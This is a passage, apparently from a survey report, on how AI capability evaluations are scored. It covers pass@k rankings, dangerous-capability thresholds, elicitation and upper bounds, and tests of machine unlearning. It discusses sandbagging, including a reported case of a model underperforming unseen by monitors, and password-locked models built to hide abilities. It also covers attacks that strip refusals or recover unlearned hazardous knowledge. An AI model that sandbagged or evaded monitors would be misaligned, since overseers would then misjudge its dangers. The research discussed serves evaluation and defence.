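where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. With five successes in 500 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 9.6 per cent, which the laboratory can compare with results from ten-attempt tests. Another paper with the title *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this estimator assumes independent draws for the same prompt. It also works only downwards: ten attempts without a success reveal little about what 500 would have found.

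Even if the two laboratories use equal numbers of prompts, they need to use the same prompts or draw them at random from the same collection, because ten near-copies of one question cover a much narrower range than ten unrelated approaches.

### Rankings that change with the rule

Huang and colleagues' auditing test shows the same reversals with real models. A run passed only if it met every criterion on the task's checklist.

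| Model | Average over eight runs | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

GPT-6 Astra beats Grok 4.6 if one success is enough but loses to it under the other two rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest average of all eleven models but ties for third place on tasks passed every time. Kimi K3 has almost the same average but passes no task every time. A tester worried about what a model might do given several tries should therefore rank Kimi K3 above Gemini 3.8 Flash, while an accountant who wants dependable work should do the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 leads under every rule, so a model with a large enough lead can stay first whichever rule is used.

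Training can produce a similar reversal. Yue and colleagues compared small open models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers in maths and programming. The trained models were better on a single try, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. This does not always happen. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar crossover on a maths competition for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout.

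A prompt's wording can also change how models rank when the number of attempts is the same. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single change that preserved the meaning altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, including those where only neighbouring models swapped places. Extra quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking most, while spaces around punctuation left it mostly unchanged.

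### What a reader needs to recompute the verdict

Testers help readers most by publishing the table of results before combining them. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) uses a table with a row for each question and a column for each trial. If the columns also identify the prompts, a reader can calculate the average, the worst case and the "all" score, or choose a rule in between. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu et al., 2026) gives one such rule, which is to count the prompts on which a model behaves as desired with at least a stated probability. For the hospital, the table would have 500 cells per method. Testers who cannot safely publish a dangerous prompt can give it a code and still publish its results.

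Without such a table, readers often cannot correct a bad comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many attack studies define their success rates ambiguously, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. The report should give the number of attempts per item, including any the testers discarded, and the rule for stopping. If testers stop at the first success, they can still calculate a worst-case score, but the missing attempts make a simple average misleading.

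The report should also include the settings. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's average from 44 to 71 per cent by changing only its reasoning effort, from medium to maximum. Readers also need to know whether every model received the same prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that a developer can move a model up a leaderboard by choosing its best prompt while the others keep their defaults.

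If another language model grades the answers, the report should include the grading prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded such prompts and found that models changed places in 43 per cent of comparisons on a reading test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using twelve grading prompts. The safest and least safe models were the same under every prompt, but the order of those in the middle varied. For multiple-choice tests, the report should also give the score that guessing would achieve under the same scoring rule and number of tries.

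Finally, the reader needs the number of items and a margin of error. Hariri and colleagues found that "at least one success" rankings of eleven models on two maths competitions often did not stabilize within 80 trials per question. They advise against naming a winner when the models' intervals overlap. In the auditing test, the gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks passed all eight times is two tasks, eight against six.

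## What must a dangerous-capability evaluation show?

Before releasing a new model, leading AI companies test whether it could help somebody cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. They compare the results with thresholds set in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

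Testers can show that a model crosses a threshold by finding one elicitation that gets it to do what the threshold describes. To rule the threshold out, they have to show that no elicitation available to the relevant people would work, and some of those people may have more time, money or skill than the testers.

Sometimes testers can neither demonstrate a dangerous capability nor rule it out. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, which said that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited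 to add safeguards until a test demonstrated these capabilities, Astra might have gone without those safeguards for most of August.

A model can cross this threshold by finding unknown security flaws and writing working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". An evaluation can show this with a single set of tools and instructions, but the model must succeed against many targets with it. Reaching the same result with an expert guiding the model by hand does not show that the model crosses this threshold, although real attackers may well work that way.

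### From a risk to an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, Redwood Research) defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Test results alone give only a lower bound, so testers also need an argument that nobody else will get the model to score much higher.

Clymer divides the work into four steps. Testers choose a risk metric, such as the chance that a novice grows a dangerous virus with the model's help. Since they can't safely test this directly, they build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or includes easier parts of it. They then elicit the best performance they can on the proxy task and extrapolate from the result to the risk metric.

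One of Wallace and colleagues' proxy tasks is a set of questions about laboratory work. Biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online. They introduced mistakes into each procedure and described what would go wrong, and the model had to work out the cause. The questions are harmless, but they test a skill that somebody growing a virus would need.

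Ruling out a danger and showing that it exists may require different proxy tasks. To rule out a danger, the proxy must test something the attacker needs, so that failing the test means failing at the real task. A proxy can show that the danger exists only if success on it is enough for success at the real task, and such proxies are much rarer. Wallace and colleagues say that a good score on their hacking tests does not guarantee High capability, while a poor score strongly indicates that the model lacks key skills. Even a poor score may not rule out the danger, because the attacker could get the missing skill elsewhere, perhaps from a knowledgeable friend or a second model.

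At the elicitation step, testers use stand-ins for two things they cannot observe. One is a red team, a group that attacks the model on the developer's behalf, in place of its future attackers. Clymer considers it fairly easy to judge whether a red team is good enough by comparing its labour and skill with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. The contractors don't outnumber everyone who publishes better prompts and tools, but they can read the same publications as the terrorists.

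The other stand-in is the model under test, which may behave differently once in use. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to appear safe. Clymer thought that models at the time were barely capable of the reasoning this requires. That is less reassuring now, because OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade.

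Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging, but only if the model holds back on the training tasks, because the training corrects it for scoring worse on those tasks. In Clymer's example, a developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training may not remove the sandbagging. The developer then sees a low score and wrongly concludes that the model cannot collude.

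An honest model can also score too low after fine-tuning. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants. Training such an agent to copy human demonstrations could replace its best strategy with a worse one. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because it rewards results, but it can reward only strategies that the model tries.

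### What does it mean that a model "can" do something?

A threshold also needs a rule for how often the model must succeed. Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that one success is not enough. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer a language model has given, but hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic or write malware.

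Requiring success every time would be too strict, since a skilled person also fails in bad light or when distracted. Harding and Sharadin's proposal, which philosophers call a conditional analysis, is roughly that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, under which the model reliably succeeds across different instances of the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. With b for the conditions and r for the required reliability, this is approximately

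∃b: P(success at X | the model tries X, conditions b) ≥ r

The definition therefore combines an existential claim about conditions with a rate claim about attempts.

"Trying" here need not involve any intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by changing the input. If someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, it will give the right answer without adding. Changing 23 to 24 exposes this, because the model still answers 57. A model that is trying to add should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording changes.

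On this account, a refusal is not evidence of inability. Safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. A filter that blocks every harmful output also leaves the model's ability intact, although the product as a whole lacks it. Harding and Sharadin admit that their analysis has trouble with a model that would never try under any prompt. Intuitively, such a model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

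Suppose testers ask a model 50 times to write a working attack on a particular program, and it succeeds once. The model can do it if one success is enough, but not if it must succeed every time. Under the conditional analysis, the answer depends on the other 49 replies. If all of them were refusals, the model made only one attempt, which is too few to establish reliability, so the testers should remove the refusals and run the test again. If all 49 were failed attempts, the success rate is 2 per cent, which is not reliable in any ordinary sense. But Harding and Sharadin add in a footnote that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be a concern.

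They don't say how to set the number. It should depend partly on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking a program can run each attempt on a private copy and see at once whether it works. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 150 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so generating 150 and keeping whatever works succeeds reliably. A novice with 50 sets of instructions for growing a virus has no quick way to find the good one, and each trial may take weeks. A 2 per cent success rate should therefore count as "can" for the program's attacker, but it is close to "cannot" for the novice.

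Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). The company reasoned that somebody could probably improve a 10 per cent success rate easily. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would pass only about 18 per cent of the time, so the rule would usually miss the attack-writing model above.

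### How much do testers miss?

To measure what an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose real ability they know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, made hidden abilities harder to recover by adapting circuit breaking to disrupt the model's internal processing when the password is missing. The researchers then tried to recover the abilities with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought back the hidden ability in models with and without circuit breaking,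 but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the circuit-broken models. Testers who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not write the programs.

Clymer points out that developers built all such models to underperform, and that a model that came to underperform by itself might respond differently to elicitation. Researchers can also check only whether a method recovers a level of skill they have already seen, so these experiments can't show whether it would find an ability that nobody has observed.

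There is also evidence from ordinary evaluations. Stein-Perlman collected several cases in which a company's score for a model was far below what others, or the company itself, later obtained:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR, an independent evaluator) | Different testers and set-up |
| A set of hacking tests, Meta's model | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
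| An AI research test, Google DeepMind's model | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |

Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show the typical error. Anthropic had also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Still, the cases show that the error can be large enough to reverse an evaluation's conclusion. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled out the danger.

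The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The institute, part of the UK government, standardised its own methods in response. Under its checklist, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, try every prompting technique that might help and record both what worked and what did not. They also consider which attackers could use each technique, since attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

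Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use to report results. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets, a method it takes from the UK institute. Testers explore by hand with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. An inflated score matters most when testers claim that a model has crossed a threshold. If even the inflated score is below the threshold, the case that the model has not crossed it is stronger.

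The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also advises against always giving every model the same prompt. Identical prompts make sense when evaluators are testing the prompt itself, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do.

### Testing an open model as an attacker would

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to establish an upper bound, in an unusually thorough way, before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so testing only the version OpenAI planned to release was not enough. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and several million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as this attacker might,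 using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including some about laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. On one test covering every stage of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

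For hacking, they trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find hidden text. The training raised its score on separate professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated company networks, it never succeeded without hints. Training on successful examples from another model and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points.

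Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. They thought that many tries might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter attackers who need to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same success rate may therefore be dangerous in one kind of attack and nearly harmless in another.

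The failures are harder to interpret. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues interpret these as general weaknesses that more hacking practice would not fix. But they acknowledge that their software around the model was simple, and that other researchers had improved results with systems that keep track of progress and delegate parts of a task. Such systems address these weaknesses, so some of the failures may have been due to poor elicitation.

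OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even with this fine-tuning, the model did not reach High capability in either field. It describes the aim as testing a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The elicitation set therefore includes fine-tuning by a capable attacker, but "reasonable" and "feasibly" leave its limits unclear.

### What do the 2026 system cards rule out?

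Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold".

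In the June card, Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So it was considering what these attackers could get from the model itself, and its verdict on CB-2 did not depend on the model refusing. But the verdicts as worded don't specify a budget, a number of attempts or a limit on fine-tuning, so readers have to work out from the tests what "falls short" covers.

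OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access", which is true if even one set of tools is enough. A claim that Astra stays below the threshold would require more detail, because readers would need to know which tools the testers tried and which they left out.

### Do the results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman argues that, poor elicitation aside, company reports mostly fail to explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI rated it below High without saying what result would have changed that rating. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model can be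 dangerous too. The openly uncertain verdicts of 2026 improve on these 2025 examples, but admitting uncertainty doesn't tell readers which results would reverse a verdict.

Developers have three main answers to the charge of under-elicitation. One is to leave a safety margin, so the model stays below the threshold even if the tests missed something. Clymer accepts this for small errors. But the margin must be as large as the likely error, and no ordinary margin would have covered Meta's jump from 5 to 100 per cent.

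Developers also test versions trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This removes one large source of error, as the biology score of zero shows, but it does not supply missing tools or reveal sandbagging on a few chosen tasks. The last reply is that tests need to match only realistic attackers, not ideal ones. A developer can legitimately limit the elicitation set this way if it describes those attackers and uses testers who are at least as skilled.

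A reader who replied to Stein-Perlman's post defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that a model may do well on the tests and still be of little practical use, because real work requires long memory and learning on the job, which the tests don't measure. If so, easy proxy tasks lead to overestimates of the danger, while poor elicitation leads to underestimates. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody has measured either well enough to rely on that.

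### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the model being too weak to cause the harm, whatever its users ask. It is attractive because it doesn't depend on refusals, filters or the model's good behaviour, all of which an attacker may get around. But it makes a bounded universal claim, and has to declare the assumptions behind it. For gpt-oss and biological weapons, they are roughly these:

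| What the argument assumes | The assumption for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the skills tested. | A novice needs help with tasks such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. |
| The cut-off score is low enough. | A model no more capable than o3 is below High. |
| The attackers stay within stated limits. | They have expertise and several million dollars, but cannot build a comparable model. |
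| The testers do at least as well as those attackers. | OpenAI's training methods are as good as anything the attackers would use. |
| The model is not holding back. | Fine-tuning removed both refusals and any sandbagging. |
| Elicitation methods don't improve too much. | Later tools and training methods will not lift the model above the threshold. |

OpenAI's training methods were among the best in the world, so the assumption about the testers' skill was reasonable at the time. The cut-off is more doubtful. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was generally no better than o3 at biology, but Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI had not explained its verdict that o3 was below High. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it may have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

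Developers also need to say how many failed attempts their claim is based on. The European Union's code of practice for AI sets its own requirements for elicitation.

The assumption about future methods depends most on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, Clymer recommends repeating the evaluation as tools and training methods improve, so the developer can respond when the earlier conclusion no longer holds. OpenAI can also repeat its tests on gpt-oss, but it cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

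## When has a model unlearned something?

A developer may want to remove part of what a trained model has learned, such as a patient's record, the text of a novel or a method for making a virus more infectious. The surest way is to delete the material from the training data and train a new model, but that costs too much to repeat for every removal request. Machine unlearning is a cheaper substitute. The developer collects the unwanted material in a forget set, then changes the model to remove that material while keeping its other abilities.

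*K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into two families. Weight-based methods train the model further, for example to make correct answers less likely or to have it reply that it does not know. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt, the model's internal activity or its output each time it runs. They preserve the model's general abilities, but the information may still be in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the added step.

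### Three claims of rising strength

"The model has unlearned X" can mean at least three things, each with a larger elicitation set than the last.

| Claim | What it covers | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the information when asked normally. | Ordinary questions | A hosted chatbot that should not reveal something by accident |
| No prompt recovers the information. | Every prompt within stated limits, including an attacker's | Hazardous knowledge in a model that people can reach only through prompts |
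| No cheap fine-tuning recovers it. | Those prompts, plus fine-tuning within a stated budget | Released weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune |

A shop's customers are not trying to extract a stranger's address from its chatbot, so the shop mainly needs a rate claim about how often the chatbot reveals one. The other two claims are bounded universal claims. Somebody who wants a dangerous recipe will reword the question many times and copy other people's jailbreaks. People who download a model can also change it however they like. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge for the safety of open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private may still need the third claim if it fears somebody will steal them.

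### Asking in many wordings

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails under every wording and context they try. They use other language models to paraphrase each question. They also ask each paraphrase again after three answered questions on topics the model should remember, which encourages it to answer. A separate model judges whether each reply is correct. If c_ij is 1 when the reply to version j of question i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score over N questions is

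(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ c_ij

This is a worst-case score, and a lower score means better unlearning. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and used nine paraphrases per question. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget set less likely, and gradient difference also trains it on material it should keep. DPO and NPO adapt methods for teaching a model which replies people prefer.

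| Method | Correct with one wording | Correct with at least one version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 22.1% |

Gradient difference appears to have removed everything when the model is tested with one wording, but the model still answers more than a fifth of the questions when it is tested with all of them. NPO beats DPO with one wording and loses to it with all of them, which is a real case of the reversal in the invented hospital example. On fill-in-the-blank questions about the same people, DPO beats NPO on both scores.

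The original model's score also rises by 17.5 points, from 61.1 to 78.6 per cent, so poor unlearning does not explain all of the rise in an unlearned model's score. The right comparison for 22.1 per cent is therefore 78.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also wrote 100 questions about five less famous historical events, with names, dates and places as answers so that lucky guesses would be rare. On these questions, worst-case scoring raised the apparent knowledge of one unlearned model by 43 points. Adding hints and fill-in-the-blank versions then raised one method's score by one point and left the others unchanged. This suggests that the test had already revealed most of the knowledge that simple rewording could reveal. However, it covered only single questions in English, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily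 carry over to others.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of models. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of nearly 1,300 four-option biology questions that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They varied the prompts in ways that included adding examples, translating the questions, changing their style, simplifying their vocabulary and putting irrelevant text in front of them. One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had cut accuracy to around 30 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Adding irrelevant text in another language raised it to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the original model. With this one change, the model's margin over guessing was more than three quarters of the original's.

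The other methods held up, though some had damaged the model. Most of these methods disrupt or redirect the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic.

| Methods | Effect of rewording | General ability after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | Rose to 57.3% with one kind of prompt | Largely intact |
| RMU, PB&J, RR | No significant change | Close to the original model's |
| TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise, RMU+LAT | Little change | Lower than the original model's |

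A model that has become worse at everything will also fail reworded questions, so the robustness of the last group may be partly a side effect. The format of the replies also affects the scores. Only 40 per cent of the RMU model's replies consisted of a valid option letter, and about 40 per cent of those were right. Jang and colleagues scored the rest as guesses, which brought overall accuracy down to about 30 per cent. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. The probes did not work on RMU with any prompt, but they began to succeed on ELM when the irrelevant text was present.

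### Fine-tuning and other tampering

An unlearned model may have lost the information or merely the tendency to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning procedure has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the procedure, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

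I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can check directly whether a model still holds a fact after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger tested for hidden facts by fine-tuning. They took facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they fine-tuned the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. If the facts in the fifth group were gone, training on the others should not have brought them back. With all three unlearning methods they tried, accuracy on facts the model had learned in its original training returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

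Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested all three claims on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then asked the resulting models the WMDP-Bio questions plainly, with five kinds of prompt attack, and with six kinds of tampering (changing the weights or the internal activity). The table shows the most successful attack of each kind and a score for conversation quality.

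| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
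| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |

The methods rank differently depending on which claim is tested. ELM is first on plain questions, seventh against prompts and last against tampering, where it does no better than the original model. RR is second and RMU sixth against prompts, and they swap places against tampering. Differences of a point or two mean little, especially near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but ELM's fall from first to last is far too large to be noise. TAR is clearly first against tampering, but the TAR model can barely hold a conversation, so few developers would want to release it.

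Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models they tested, which included several versions from each method. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. A model that resists fine-tuning will therefore probably resist prompts too, but testers should still try prompts because there were exceptions.

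Singh and colleagues found another reversal on their historical questions. The gradient-difference model answered 2 per cent by worst-case score, and the RMU model 12 per cent. After fine-tuning on 200 general-knowledge questions about other topics, the gradient-difference model answered 51 per cent and the RMU model 14 per cent. RMU did much better here than in Che and colleagues' test, where the attacker could train on biology papers. A claim about small-scale fine-tuning should therefore state the kind of training data as well as the amount.

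In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the most resistant model came from their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea". Its longer version went from 1 per cent to 3 per cent after fine-tuning on either unrelated facts or facts about related events. A version with half as much unlearning reached 23 per cent after fine-tuning on facts about related events. They also gave an attacker the forgotten answers about two of the five events, and after 1,000 steps the model answered 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

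Newer unlearning methods can still be partly reversed. In *BLADE* (2026), fine-tuning on the forget set weakened the unlearning achieved by both the proposed method and a recent rival. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two that had lost the target knowledge with little other damage, RMU and a variant of it, regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy. Some of the others regained little because unlearning had broken them altogether, so a test that measured only recovered accuracy would have ranked the broken models as the safest.

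### Does the test teach the answer?

The *BLADE* test has the triviality problem because fine-tuning on the forget set gives the model the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that much subtler tests have the same problem. If they are right, a successful elicitation is not necessarily a counterexample to an unlearning claim.

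Their first target is the optimised prompt. In an earlier experiment, researchers had used software to find a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55 per cent. One of four options takes 2 bits to specify, so the correct answers amount to about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string itself could have supplied the answers.

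This shows only that the string could have held the answers. The software had worked on fewer than ten of the questions, although it also used the original model's internal activity as a guide. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, optimised a string on that model using seven questions, and gave the string to a copy that had not memorised the test. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from the string making the model better at multiple-choice questions in general, but either way the higher score is not evidence of failed unlearning, because the copy had not been put through unlearning.

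Fine-tuning on other facts can mislead in the same way. TOFU is a widely used unlearning test whose questions concern 200 invented authors. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. The model then did significantly better on held-out questions, although it could not have learned the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess.

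The format of the answer can matter as much as the attack. With an optimised string, one unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions, but it got only 26.3 per cent right when it had to write the answers out. In another test, RMU made written biology answers harder to elicit than from the original model, while NPO made them easier. Both methods made four-option multiple-choice answers slightly harder to elicit. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and publish how much information an elicitation puts into the model, and test the formats real users will use.

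The objection does not explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five examples, none from the forget set, raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent. Before unlearning, the model had scored 64.4 per cent. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught it that much biology.

### Comparing with a model that never learned it

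The way to separate teaching from revealing is to apply the same elicitation to a comparison model, trained in the same way but without the material. If A(M, e) is the accuracy of model M after elicitation e, U the unlearned model and C the comparison model, the evidence for leftover knowledge is

A(U, e) − A(C, e)

Anything learned during elicitation should raise both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect, along with that of lucky guesses. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same idea when it defines successful unlearning as behaving like a model retrained without the forget set.

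Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to a model, and then made the model hide some of them, which cut its accuracy on those to 35 per cent. Fine-tuning on part of the hidden set brought accuracy on the rest back to 83 per cent. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a model that had never learned any of the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent, so roughly 52 of the 83 points came from leftover knowledge. With 314 answers per model, the usual number in their tests, each score has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so a difference of less than about 8 points would have been weak evidence of leftover knowledge.

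In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs matched almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Experiments with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

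The first claim can therefore be almost entirely true while the third is false. The experiment also shows why testers should measure how quickly a model relearns. Any of the three models will learn Korean given enough Korean text, so a test at the end of a long fine-tuning run may find no difference between them.

Lee and colleagues based a remedy on the third model. They made a model unlearn a skill in the usual way, then trained a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate it. At its strongest, the scrambled version relearned the skill as slowly as a model trained without the data, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing to train. The method also made a 2-billion-parameter model more resistant to relearning, as measured by WMDP questions, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5 per cent.

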